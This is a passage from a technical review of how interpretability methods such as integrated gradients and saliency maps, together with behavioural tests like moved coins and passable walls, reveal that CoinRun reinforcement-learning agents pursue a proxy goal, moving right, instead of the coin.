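A better attribution method may not settle the matter, because the split depends on the path along which the gradient is integrated. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that integrate along a path, only the straight line always gives equal credit to two inputs that play identical roles. That is why $2cw$ splits evenly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several different sets of axioms lead to the same method, but that each fixes the path and the class of methods in advance. On a path where $c$ rises to 1 before $w$ changes, all 2 points go to the wall, because the coin adds nothing while the wall is absent. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives a more extreme example, also using a product, in which a detour gives one input credit of 1 and the other −1, although the output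 is zero at both ends.

The choice of path matters in practice for hidden layers. Shrikumar and colleagues study a method that fades in the image from a reference, such as a black image, and follows the activations as they change. Wall and coin detectors might then switch on at different brightness levels, so they could receive unequal credit if the critic multiplies their activations. Hilton's team scaled the activations directly, so all of them grew at the same rate. For a sum such as $c + w$ or $3c - w$, the attributions are the same on every path between the same endpoints. If changing only the path changed the attributions to coin and wall, that would be a sign of an interaction somewhere, though not necessarily between those two features.

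The team also replaced the integral with an average of the gradient at ten points, $\alpha = 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$. This is exact for the two sums, but for $2cw$ it gives $c$ and $w$ attributions of 1.1 each instead of 1, so the total is 2.2 instead of 2. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they advise checking the total. Ten may still be adequate in practice. Shrikumar and colleagues found that, on a network that recognises handwritten digits, using 100 points instead of 10 made almost no difference to how well the attributions predicted the effect of resetting neurons.

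What does determine $k$ is the value of all four combinations of coin and wall:

$$k = V(\text{both}) - V(\text{coin only}) - V(\text{wall only}) + V(\text{neither}).$$

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, ran experiments of this kind on a PPO agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They changed one part of the game state at a time and recorded the critic's estimate. In Crafter, an agent can mine a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. In 3,483 states, they compared all four combinations of diamond or no diamond and pickaxe or no pickaxe. In 95.6% of those states, the estimate was highest with both the diamond and the pickaxe, and they conclude that the critic has learned the rule.

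That criterion alone does not show an interaction, since $c + w$ is also highest when both objects are present. Their test with water is more decisive. They removed all visible water from 9,473 states and compared how far the estimate fell for a thirsty agent and for a fully hydrated one. When the agent's health was low, visible water raised the estimate more for the thirsty agent in 98.5% of states. If the critic only added up separate contributions, water would raise the estimate equally in both cases, so the critic must combine them in some other way.

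A critic trained with PPO can therefore learn interactions, but this doesn't show that the Hilton network has one between the coin and the wall. Crafter agents can come across water whether or not they are thirsty, so their training can teach them the difference. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin never appears without the wall, so a critic's estimate for a coin alone is an extrapolation.

### Attribution to the actor

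Everything so far concerns the critic, which doesn't choose the actions. The same method works for the actor, but an attribution to one action's score isn't enough to show an effect on behaviour. The actor's last layer produces a score $z$ for each of nine actions, and a *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So a coin could have a large positive attribution to the score for "right" and no effect on behaviour, if it raised every other score equally.

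Shrikumar and colleagues met the same problem with their digit network, and they subtracted a neuron's average contribution to all the classes from its contribution to each one. For CoinRun, one could attribute the difference between two scores,

$$z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{left}} = \log \frac{\pi(\text{right})}{\pi(\text{left})},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of each action. This would measure how much the coin tips the agent towards moving right over moving left. A fuller analysis would include jumps and diagonal moves, since most of the nine actions aren't simply left or right.

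Hilton and his colleagues say their interface can be used to explore what influences both the value function and the policy, and that the method applies to any output. But the attribution maps they discuss are for the value function, and they report no attribution of an action to the coin. The interface also shows the network's outputs and the action sampled at each step, so a viewer can see what the agent did when a coin appeared, but can't tell from these maps how much the coin contributed to that choice.

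"Understanding RL Vision" examines the actor's choices in levels that the agent failed. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The agent drifted too far right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. In a third, it fell short of a platform that had dropped out of view. These cases suggest that the actor relies on seeing hazards and platforms, but none concerns the coin.

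Attributing the actor's scores on ordinary levels would take little effort and be worth doing, but the result would probably be hard to interpret. The agent is already running right when the coin appears, so even an actor that pursues coins might not need the coin to raise its score for moving right. A small attribution to the coin therefore wouldn't show that the actor ignores coins. A large one wouldn't show that it pursues them, because it might use the coin only as a sign that the end is near and keep going for that reason. Collinearity also affects the actor as it does the critic, because the coin and the wall are both cues for the same move.

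### Saliency maps of five CoinRun agents

More recently, Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained five agents on the Procgen version of CoinRun: a deep Q-network, a PPO agent, and three that also received a "curiosity" reward for reaching situations they could not yet predict well. At five points in training, he made *saliency maps*, which highlight the regions of the input image that most influence an output.

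Pandev used two methods, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Grad-CAM weights each channel of a convolutional layer by its average gradient and adds the channels up to give a coarse heat map. LRP passes an output score back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues had shown that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, so its results partly depend on how a network implements that function.

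Pandev reports that one of the curious agents gradually came to focus on platform edges and collectible objects, while the deep Q-network's maps stayed diffuse. By his measure, the highlighted area covered 37.6% of the image for that curious agent, 31.5% for the PPO agent and 28.1% for the deep Q-network. The coin is the only collectible in CoinRun, so the focus on collectibles could be evidence that some agents attend to it, but he doesn't say whether the actor-critic agents' maps explain the actor or the critic, and the difference is crucial here.

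Each agent also trained on only 10 levels for 1 million steps, less than a hundredth of what the Langosco networks had. With so few levels, the agents may well have memorised them, like the networks that Hilton's team trained on 100 levels. Pandev measured how well each agent represents the game by training a separate network on the frames that agent collected, so his measures describe what the agents encountered more than what they computed.

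*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) had already argued that saliency maps like these are useful for forming hypotheses but don't establish explanations. It collected 46 claims about the behaviour of Atari agents from 11 papers that used the maps to explain it, such as a claim that a Pong agent attends to little besides its own paddle. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the use of saliency maps with game agents as mainly exploratory.

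Pandev reports no test with a moved coin. He trained his agents on standard CoinRun levels, where a coarse heat map centred on the coin would usually also cover part of the end wall.

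## Behaviour and value estimates when the coin or the wall is changed

Attribution on ordinary levels can't separate the coin from the end wall, because the two always appear together. Between 2021 and 2023, several teams separated them by moving the coin, hiding it, or letting the character walk through the end wall. They recorded where the agent went and, in some tests, what the critic predicted.

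### How often agents get a moved coin

Koch, Langosco and their co-authors revised their 2021 paper, changing its title and the order of authors. The new version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022), reports that the agent's preference for the end of the level was consistent across ten random seeds. A seed here fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting weights.

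These agents still get some of the moved coins. The character crosses most of the level on its way to the end and touches many coins by accident, so a success rate means little without the rate for an agent that ignores coins. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report both in *CoinRun*. They retrained an agent by the same recipe and ran it on 50,000 moved-coin levels, where it got the coin in 59.13%. A scripted policy that switched at random between running right, jumping right, and pressing right and down got it in 55.50%.

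With that many levels, a gap of 3.63 points is far too large to be chance. But the trained agent also avoids enemies and lava, so it survives to bump into more coins, and Armstrong and colleagues think this may explain the whole gap. One of their episodes is better evidence than the averages that the agent ignores the coin. The agent reaches the end wall, where there is nothing left to reach on the right, and keeps jumping against it instead of turning back for the coin in view to its left. But the network never saw a coin on that side of the screen in training, so the episode is weaker evidence about coins that lie ahead.

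The same paper promotes a proprietary remedy from the company Aligned AI. An agent that continued training on moved-coin levels with this method did turn back for coins, and it got 71.70% of them. The relevant range therefore runs from about 55% to over 70%, and 59% is close to the bottom of it.

Scores in CoinRun depend a lot on chance, and also on how the network picks its actions. Keshari (2026) found in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that pressing buttons at random earns 3.28 points out of 10 on ordinary levels at the easy setting, which means reaching the coin in about one level in three. Keshari's trained agents scored 5.72 when they drew actions from the actor's probabilities and 3.57 when they always took the most probable action. Those agents trained for only 8 million steps, and the difference should be smaller for a network that strongly favours one action in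 each image.

An agent can also score low because it has lost skill and dies or gets stuck more often in the changed levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) accounts for this by scoring agents on both the proxy and the intended target. The equivalent in CoinRun is to count how often the agent reaches the end of the level, which is why Langosco and his co-authors define misgeneralization as missing the coin but still reaching the end.

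The coin feature described earlier belongs to the Hilton network. In 2021 the Langosco team downloaded the published network and ran it on their moved-coin levels. Like their own agents, it ignored the coin and went right to the end of the level, unless it ran into the coin by accident. They described this outcome without giving counts. The missing velocity squares in these levels might make the agent clumsier, but they don't obviously explain why a capable agent would run past a coin. This informal check is the only direct evidence that the network with the known coin feature also ignores moved coins.

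### What a few moved coins in training do

Langosco and his co-authors also trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in 0 to 20% of the training levels. Misgeneralization fell sharply when the coin was moved in just 2% of levels, to roughly a third in the 2021 version of the experiment.

This is a surprisingly small amount of evidence. Armstrong's standard agent missed about 41% of moved coins. If 2% of levels have a moved coin, an agent that ignores coins loses about

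$$0.02 \times 0.41 \approx 0.8\%$$

of the reward it could earn. PPO finds that difference and acts on it. The network design can therefore learn to steer towards coins, and the coin is clear enough in the small images for it to do so. What ordinary levels lack is any reward for it.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) repeated the experiment with a different agent, a network with a memory trained with V-MPO, another actor-critic method. They averaged over ten seeds and tested each trained agent on 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with the coin always at the end again ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle.

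They also trained agents on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost part. A range covering the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to go for coins anywhere in the level. Because positions came in steps of 10%, this range contained only three, at 80%, 90% and 100% of the way along. The coin was therefore short of the end in about two thirds of the training levels, far more than 2%, but it was never far from the end. An agent that has learned to steer to a coin at the 80% mark can apparently do the same at the 30% mark without training there.

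Memory alone doesn't stop an agent from ignoring the coin. The Langosco networks can't remember a coin that has scrolled out of view, but DeepMind's agent could in principle remember it and turn back. In the videos on the team's companion site, *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent trained with the coin at the end misses the coin, goes to the end, and earns nothing before time runs out. Its failure to turn back isn't surprising, because training never rewarded it for remembering a coin.

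A small amount of variety doesn't always work well. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, Langosco and his co-authors gradually enlarged the region around that corner where the cheese could appear. The agents kept using the location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

### The invisible coin

Both teams ran agents in levels with an invisible coin to find out how often an agent would hit a coin it completely ignored. Their results seem to conflict.

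Langosco and colleagues drew the invisible-coin result as a baseline across their chart of failure rates. They note that even agents that had never seen a moved coin in training misgeneralized less often than this baseline. This suggests that these agents mostly ignore the coin but pick it up somewhat more often when it is visible.

The chart doesn't quite establish that. Every moved-coin level ends in one of three ways: the agent gets the coin (call the share of such levels $C$), it dies or gets stuck ($D$), or it reaches the end without the coin ($E$). The misgeneralization rate is

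$$E = 1 - C - D.$$

Let $C_0$, $D_0$ and $E_0$ be the same shares when the coin is invisible. If the baseline is $E_0$, $E$ could be lower because the agent gets more coins or because it dies more often when there is a coin in an unfamiliar place. We can't tell which from the chart's other curve, for failures of capability, because the team measured it on the training levels.

If the baseline is $1 - C_0$, the share of levels in which the agent misses the invisible coin, the comparison is even weaker, because that share includes levels in which the agent dies. For example, a hypothetical agent might get the coin in 55% of levels, die in 10% and reach the end without the coin in 35%, whether or not it can see the coin. Its misgeneralization rate of 35% would be below the baseline of 45%, even though seeing the coin made no difference. The paper describes the baseline as the rate at which an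 agent would capture an invisible coin, which fits this second reading slightly better.

Shah and colleagues instead compared average rewards, which depend only on $C$. Their original agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, and they conclude that it gets coins by happening to run into them. This comparison is easier to interpret because it uses the same agent in both conditions and counts only coins. The result contrasts with the first reading of the Langosco chart, but the two agents differ in training method, memory and size, so one could be slightly sensitive to coins while the other isn't.

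Even if the agent really did collect extra coins, it wouldn't necessarily be pursuing them. It might, for instance, jump more when a yellow object appears ahead, and so hit more coins that hang above its path. A test for pursuit would have to check whether the agent leaves its usual path when the coin is off to one side, rather than just count the coins it collects. On present evidence, any effect of the coin on the actor is small, and its nature is unknown.

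### What the critic predicts

The actor doesn't use the critic's value estimates to choose moves, so the critic could still assign a high value to a moved coin while the agent runs past it.

In 2021 the Langosco team plotted the agent's value estimate over one episode on a level where the coin had been moved. They thought it plausible, but not certain, that the estimate reacted to the coin. The estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the end wall.

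One episode is weak evidence for either claim. The value estimate also changes when an enemy comes into view or the agent clears a gap, so a small rise near the coin could have another cause. One coin in one place also can't show how the critic responds to coins in general. The large rise at the wall is stronger evidence, but the response could be modest in most other levels.

The 2022 revision replaced the trace with a comparison of averages. Koch and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and averaged the critic's value estimates for each group. The average was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether the coin was visible made no significant difference at any stage.

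This is close to the test that attribution on ordinary levels could not replace. In the toy critic $pc + qw + kcw$, where $c$ stands for the coin and $w$ for the wall, adding a coin changes the estimate by $p$ if the wall is absent and by $p + k$ if it is present. If neither change is noticeable, then $p$ and $k$ are close to zero and $q$ accounts for the whole rise at the end of a level. The function $2w$ fits this result, and it predicts reward on ordinary levels as well as the three functions considered earlier, $c + w$, $3c - w$ and $2cw$. Those three don't fit, because each gives a coin beside the wall a clear positive effect.

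The main reason for caution is that this is a Langosco network. The Hilton network's critic gave coins positive attribution on ordinary levels, and its value estimate jumped when it misclassified a bit of background as a coin, so $2w$ looks wrong for that network. The two critics may really differ, and no one has reported the same comparison of averages for the Hilton network.

"No significant difference" also depends on how small a difference the test could detect. The 950 images were divided among several stages and between images with and without a coin. Suppose there were ten stages, with about 48 images in each group, and estimates within a group typically varied by 10 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on a difference would then be about 4 points. A test with these invented numbers could easily miss an effect as small as the 3 points by which the false coin raised the estimate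 in the Hilton network.

The third concern is that the comparison sorts images by whether a coin is visible, not by which side of the character it is on. An agent that never turns back can still collect a coin ahead, but a coin behind means that it has missed the level's only reward. If the critic raised its estimate for one and lowered it for the other, the two effects could cancel in the average. The critic had no chance to learn about coins behind the character in training, so there is no particular reason to expect this. Computing separate averages for each side would be an easy way to settle the question.

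The comparison still supports the fairly strong conclusion that, in the Langosco networks, the end of the level affects the critic's value estimates much more than the coin does, even when the coin is absent. These averages don't show whether the critic responds to the wall itself or to something that appears with it, such as the open ground in front of it.

### A wall the agent can walk through

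On a moved-coin level, running right and heading for the end wall produce the same path. To tell the two apart, Koch and colleagues made the end wall passable, so the agent could either stop at the wall or keep going right.

| What the actor pursues | Coin moved | End wall passable |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| The end wall (location proxy) | Runs past the coin to the wall | Stays at the wall or comes back to it |
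| Moving right (directional proxy) | Runs past the coin to the wall | Passes through and keeps going |
| Observed | Usually runs past the coin to the wall | Passed through in all 114 cases |

In the episode that Koch and colleagues present as typical, the critic's value estimate peaked at about step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, near where the coin is in training. The estimate then fell as the agent continued right. They conclude that the critic has learned to value the wall and the actor has learned to move right, a goal they call "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

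This split is less strange given how PPO trains the two outputs. The critic is trained to predict reward, and on ordinary levels a visible end wall is an excellent sign that reward is a few steps away. The actor is trained to pick moves that turn out better than the critic predicted, which on ordinary levels are mostly moves that get the character safely further right. A rule such as "go right unless something is in the way" is enough for the actor, but it would make a poor critic, because the agent moves to the right both at the start of a level and at the end. The two outputs can therefore depend on different cues, even though they share most of a network.

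The count of 114 out of 114 is good evidence that the agent rarely stops or turns back, because a run without exceptions would be unlikely if it did so even 3% of the time. It is less clear whether an actor with a location proxy would have stopped.

A passable wall is new to the agent. On ordinary levels the character touches the coin beside the wall and the level ends, so the actor never learned what to do after reaching the wall. Once the character has passed through, the wall is on its left, where the end wall never was in training. To go back, the network would have to recognise the wall from the other side and then move left, which is rarely useful in CoinRun. An actor that headed for the end wall whenever it was ahead, and otherwise ran right by default, would also pass through in all 114 cases. The test is therefore evidence against a preference for the wall that persists when the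 wall is behind the character, but it doesn't rule out that the wall influences how the actor approaches it.

Some cues for moving right also remain after the change. One direction in the Hilton network responds to an agent or enemy moving right, so the image contains some information about which way the character is heading, even apart from the velocity squares. An actor could have learned to keep moving in its current direction. In normal play this looks like a preference for the right, because the character starts at the left end. An experimenter could distinguish the two by starting the character in the middle of a level, facing left.

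The evidence about the critic has a similar weakness. The critic's value estimate falls after the character passes the wall, but those images are unfamiliar to the critic too, which may explain the fall as much as any learned association between the wall and high value. The peak just before the wall is more informative, because the images there look much like training images. The peak also agrees with the averages from the 950 images.

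"Directional proxy" is still the best short description of the actor. It correctly predicts both the moved-coin result and the passable-wall result, while a location proxy needs an extra assumption to predict the passable-wall result. Langosco and colleagues note that the goal of heading for a tall, left-facing wall could also explain the moved-coin behaviour, but they treat the wall test as evidence against it. The term "directional proxy" describes where the character goes, but not which parts of the image the actor uses to get there.

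### When the obvious description is wrong

A second experiment from the 2022 paper shows how a reasonable description of behaviour can be wrong. Langosco and his co-authors trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. The agent seemed to choose by colour more than shape.

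Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result with over 1,000 agents and more than 10 million test episodes. They found that shrinking the picture to the 64 by 64 pixels that the agent receives erased the line in about half of the levels, but erased the gem in only about a fifth. The agent could therefore often see only one object, which left it no choice between the two. This problem is less likely in CoinRun, since agents trained with a few moved coins learn to collect them.

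The researchers then built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, with pure colours and no dead ends, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. They used an invisible object as a baseline. An agent heading for the line stepped on this object about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

Most of the 100 agents again preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. The colour channels the agents rely on explain this switch better than a preference for colour or shape that changes with the line's colour. A yellow pixel has high values in the red and green channels and a low value in the blue channel, so an agent can find a yellow line by using the red channel, the green channel, or both. An agent that relies on the green channel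 can detect a green line and a yellow gem, but a red line is much harder for it to detect. Training doesn't favour either channel, so which one an agent relies on is more or less arbitrary.

On plain black backgrounds, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green line. An agent's preference in that test explained 56% of the variation in how it chose between the yellow gem and the red line. This supports the colour-channel explanation well but leaves a lot unexplained. The researchers also trained 100 agents to find a red line, which shows up in only one channel, and expected no such split. But these agents also divided roughly in half when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers couldn't say why.

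"Prefers colour" accurately described how the maze agents behaved in the first test but was a poor predictor of the next. "Moves right" has done better so far for the CoinRun agents, but there have been few tests of it. Many of the maze agents were probably relying on the green channel, which no one could have guessed just from seeing them choose the yellow gem over the red line. It is just as hard to work out which features drive a CoinRun agent from its path alone.

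The maze study also shows how much an agent's preferences can depend on the seed. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Both CoinRun studies used ten seeds, which would almost certainly miss an exception that rare. Even if one training run in four produced an agent that pursued the coin, a set of ten runs would include no such agent about 6% of the time. There is some reason to expect less variation in CoinRun, though, because running right is much easier to learn than steering to a coin, whereas red and green are about equally easy for a maze agent to use. Agents with three different network designs and two training methods also all ran past the coin. The evidence for the passable-wall result is weaker, since Koch and colleagues report 114 cases without saying how many separately trained networks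 they came from.

With enough tests, behaviour can show an agent's preferences in more detail. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some on one goal and others on two goals in succession. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, then fitted a single score per object to three quarters of the pairs. For 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. So these agents' preferences were mostly consistent, even between objects they had never seen in training. Shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so they couldn't measure how much the preferences would change with a new random seed.

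Brown and Young also found that goals learned in the first stage persisted through the second, and that an established preference for one feature made it harder for agents to learn others. Something similar might happen within a single CoinRun training run. Moving right earns reward early in training, before the network can recognise much, and by the time it can detect a coin, steering towards one may add little reward. This is only an analogy, because Brown and Young's agents changed tasks between stages and a CoinRun agent doesn't. Saving copies of a CoinRun agent throughout training and testing each one on levels with the coin moved would show whether the agent pursues the coin at any point.

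## Repeating the analyses with the coin moved

On ordinary levels, the Hilton network's critic seemed to respond to coins, but every coin was beside the end wall. To separate the coin's effect from the wall's, the Langosco team moved the coin in 2021 and ran the same tools again. The coin mostly lost its positive attribution, and several mixed features appeared in place of the single coin feature. Hilton then pointed out problems with the method that mean both results could have other explanations.

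### What the 2021 repeat found

The team used OpenAI's published tools to map positive attributions to the value estimate on moved-coin levels, and found that the coin generally no longer had any. They showed an example and described the general pattern, but didn't count frames or measure how much the attribution had fallen. They also didn't say explicitly which network they had analysed. In his reply, Hilton took it to be his, which seems likely, since they had downloaded his network and used the tools made for it.

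A moved coin usually comes into view without the end wall, so its attribution shows how the critic responds to a coin alone, which ordinary levels can't show. That attribution would still be positive if the critic added a fixed amount for every coin, but not if it responded only to a coin and a wall together, like the product in the earlier toy example. If the finding holds, it therefore suggests that a coin raises this critic's value estimate mainly at the end of a level.

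The features were harder to interpret when the team repeated the analysis on frames from moved-coin levels. On ordinary levels, one feature clearly picks out coins. On the moved-coin levels, several features had many coins in their dataset examples, but some mixed coins with buzzsaws and others mixed them with coloured ground. None seemed to detect the coin independently of its surroundings. The team called these results "somewhat inconclusive". They thought the network was sensitive to the coin in some way that depended on context, but couldn't say exactly how.

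The network's weights were the same in both analyses, though. Away from the edges of the screen, a given patch of 24 by 24 pixels produces the same activations in layer 2b wherever the experimenters put the coin. The repeated analysis used different frames, so NMF found different directions to describe them. A coin feature can therefore "split" even if the network processes every coin as before.

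Moving the coins also changed their surroundings. A moved coin can be on ground of various colours or near a buzzsaw, so patches with a coin and coloured ground may only show where the coins now are. Better evidence that a direction responds to both a coin and a buzzsaw would be some patches with a coin and others with a buzzsaw but no coin. The team's description is too short to tell whether the features appeared together or in separate patches.

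### Hilton's reply

Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level. His objections were only about the use of the tools.

The team had mixed two versions of the game, so the Hilton network played the moved-coin levels without its velocity squares. The test images therefore differed from the training images more than the team may have realised. This could affect the coin feature in particular, because it also responds to a white velocity square and so loses one of its two uses. The critic loses its information about speed too, which could change how its later layers respond to everything else.

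To separate the two changes, one would run the network on both versions of the game, each with the coin at the end and with it moved. The most informative case is the Procgen version with the coin in its usual place. If the coin's attribution disappears there too, moving the coin wasn't the cause. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) released the weights of their network and of others trained on all 16 Procgen games, with an interface for each. One could avoid the mismatch by testing the Procgen-trained CoinRun network on the Procgen moved-coin levels.

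Hilton also noted that the team had used the moved-coin levels both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions. The interface displays only a few directions, so NMF might miss the original coin direction if its attribution on these levels were still positive but small. Its contribution would then end up in the residual. This is fairly plausible because NMF usually minimises the squared error of its approximation. If the attributions in a channel shrink to a quarter of their former size, leaving that channel out adds only a sixteenth as much error as before.

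The choice of frames may have made this worse. An agent that misses the coin can spend the rest of the level at the end wall, until time runs out at 1,000 steps. Suppose that 35% of runs miss the coin and reach the wall after 200 steps, and that the other runs end after 150 steps. Then over 60% of all frames would show the agent waiting at the wall:

$$\frac{0.35 \times 800}{0.35 \times 1000 + 0.65 \times 150} \approx 0.63.$$

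Directions fitted to such a sample would describe the end of a level well but might miss the coin. These numbers are invented, and the team may have sampled its frames in a way that avoids the problem. Hilton suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels, keeping them fixed, and computing the attributions on moved-coin levels, which would avoid the problem either way.

Suppose this test shows that the coin direction really has lost attribution. The layers up to 2b might respond less strongly to the coin, or the later layers might make less use of the response. Hilton expected a mixture of both and thought it would be interesting to check. The formula for integrated gradients already contains the two parts:

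$$\text{attribution}_i = A_i(x) \cdot \bar{g}_i(x), \qquad \bar{g}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha.$$

Here $A_i(x)$ is how strongly the network detects something at that position, and $\bar{g}_i(x)$ is how much the critic's estimate depends on it. Suppose a coin on an ordinary level has an activation of 4 and an average gradient of 0.005, so its attribution is 0.02. Suppose also that the attribution falls to 0.002 when the coin is moved. If the activation has dropped to 0.4, the network barely detects the coin. If the activation is still 4 and the gradient has dropped to 0.0005, the network detects the coin as strongly as before, but the critic's estimate barely depends on it.

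Recording both factors would show which case applies. Weak detection would make it plausible again that the agent runs past the coin because it doesn't register it. Convolution makes weak detection unlikely if the detector needs only the coin, but a detector that also needs the wall beside it would respond weakly to the moved coin. A smaller gradient would be harder to interpret, because $\bar{g}_i(x)$ depends on all the other activations in the layer. The missing wall, the missing velocity squares and the coin's unfamiliar position on the screen could each reduce it.

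Hilton's last objection was that dataset examples show only the strongest responses. A direction that gives coins a small weight can therefore still have coins in most of its examples, just as buzzsaws filled the examples of a direction that often responds to platforms. So several features with coins in their patches may not all be coin detectors. *Understanding RL Vision*, the 2020 article, had already listed the trustworthiness of dataset examples as an open question, and it warns that such methods may fail to separate the causes of a behaviour from things that only correlate with them.

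A better test would look at ordinary responses as well as extreme ones. One could paste a coin into frames that have none and record how much each direction's response changes. If a direction detects coins alone, its response should rise by a similar amount on any background, but if it also depends on the end wall, its response should rise only when the coin is beside a wall.

No one appears to have published any of these four re-runs. In later work on CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues instead changed how the agent trains, Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions, and Pandev compared saliency maps between kinds of agent. The re-runs would need only the published weights and a set of moved-coin levels for each version of the game, with no new training. At present, the 2021 attribution result is a plausible first observation about the Hilton network's critic, and the feature result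 provides very little evidence about how the network detects coins.

### Pixel maps of the critic

For the 2022 revision of their paper, Koch and colleagues used a simpler attribution method that doesn't depend on finding features. For each frame, they calculated the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to every pixel and averaged it over the three colour channels to make a map. They divided each map by its largest absolute value and blurred it, then shaded positive pixels blue and negative ones red.

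The end wall had large attributions on both ordinary and moved-coin levels. The coin, enemies and buzzsaws had large attributions only occasionally. The signs were often hard to understand, as they had been for Hilton's team, and buzzsaws sometimes had positive attributions. Koch and colleagues therefore looked only at the size of the attributions. They concluded only that the end wall appears to matter more than the coin, and that the coin might still be somewhat important for the value estimate.

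This caution is suitable, and the processing of the maps gives further reason for it, because the gradients are averaged across the colour channels. Suppose a critic detects the coin by its yellowness, and the gradients at some pixel are +2 for red, +2 for green and −4 for blue. Their average is zero, so the pixel would look irrelevant even though the critic is very sensitive to its colour. If the same critic recognises the wall more by brightness than by colour, averaging would make the coin look less important relative to the wall than it is.

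Blurring can have a similar effect. The filter covers 5 by 5 pixels, and its corners count about 85% as much as its centre, so it nearly averages the block, and neighbouring positive and negative gradients largely cancel. A long wall whose gradients mostly share a sign would fade less than a small coin with mixed signs. The blurred maps don't make clear whether the wall's gradients do share a sign, but anyone with the network could check by taking absolute values before averaging and blurring.

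Because each map is scaled so that its strongest pixel counts as 1, a frame in which nothing affects the estimate much can look as vivid as one in which something affects it greatly. The maps therefore allow a direct comparison between the coin and the end wall only in frames that contain both. On moved-coin levels the two are usually in different frames, so the maps can't show how the effect of a coin halfway through the level compares with that of the wall at the end.

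Even an unprocessed gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes to the image. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) criticised plain gradient maps because following the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images. A pixel can have a large gradient because a meaningless change in its colour would affect the critic, even if removing the whole object would not.

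The maps agree with the earlier comparison of average value estimates, in which the end of the level made a large difference and a visible coin made no significant difference. That comparison is stronger evidence because it uses real frames and the critic's actual output. Together, they make it likely that the critic in the Langosco networks depends more on the end wall, or something near it, than on the coin.

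### From the critic to the policy

Many readers learned of the 2021 results from a summary in the Alignment Newsletter by Rohin Shah, later the first author of DeepMind's replication. He wrote that, according to the tools from the Hilton study, the policy and the value function both attend much more to the right wall than to the coin.

The Langosco team had presented attribution results only for the value function. Their best evidence about the wall was a plot of the value estimate over a single run, which doesn't require attribution tools. They knew about the policy only from watching the agent run past the coin. Shah's summary that the policy pays attention to the wall is a claim about which part of the image the actor uses, and no one had measured that. His reading is understandable, because the team had written that both the actor and the critic seemed to have learned to favour the proxy.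 The passable-wall test, however, gives some reason to think that the actor and the critic differ in whether they pay attention to the wall.

Evidence from other games also suggests that a map of the critic is a poor substitute for a map of the actor. Greydanus and colleagues mapped both outputs for agents playing Atari games and found that the most important regions were generally very different. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The actor came to depend on the ball and paddle, and the critic on the upper left of the screen, where the agent was tunnelling through the bricks. These agents' actor and critic shared one network, as they do in the CoinRun agents.

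### Hint pixels in Atari games

Saliency maps can sometimes expose an agent that succeeds for the wrong reason. To test this, Greydanus and colleagues encoded a strong "expert" agent's most probable action as a row of pixels at the top of each frame. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices, which those agents could do by reading the added pixels. They trained control agents in the same way but made the added pixels random, so these agents had to use the rest of the image.

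After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers couldn't tell the cheating agents from the controls by watching them play. But the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, and the cheating agents' maps highlighted the hints.

To make a map, the researchers blurred one small region of the frame at a time and measured how much the actor's scores changed. If $z(x)$ is the list of scores for the original image and $x'$ is the image with one region blurred, the importance of the region is

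$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert^2.$$

They used the same formula for the critic, replacing the scores with the value estimate. Blurring an object makes its position uncertain without adding new edges or colours, so it is a more meaningful change to the image than a step along the gradient.

The maps also helped non-experts. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of a cheating agent and a control agent playing Breakout. From the videos alone, 15 students thought the cheating agent had the more robust strategy and 11 chose the control. With the maps added, 8 chose the cheating agent and 18 chose the control. Of the 31 students, 21 said the cheating agent mainly used the hint pixels to make its decisions.

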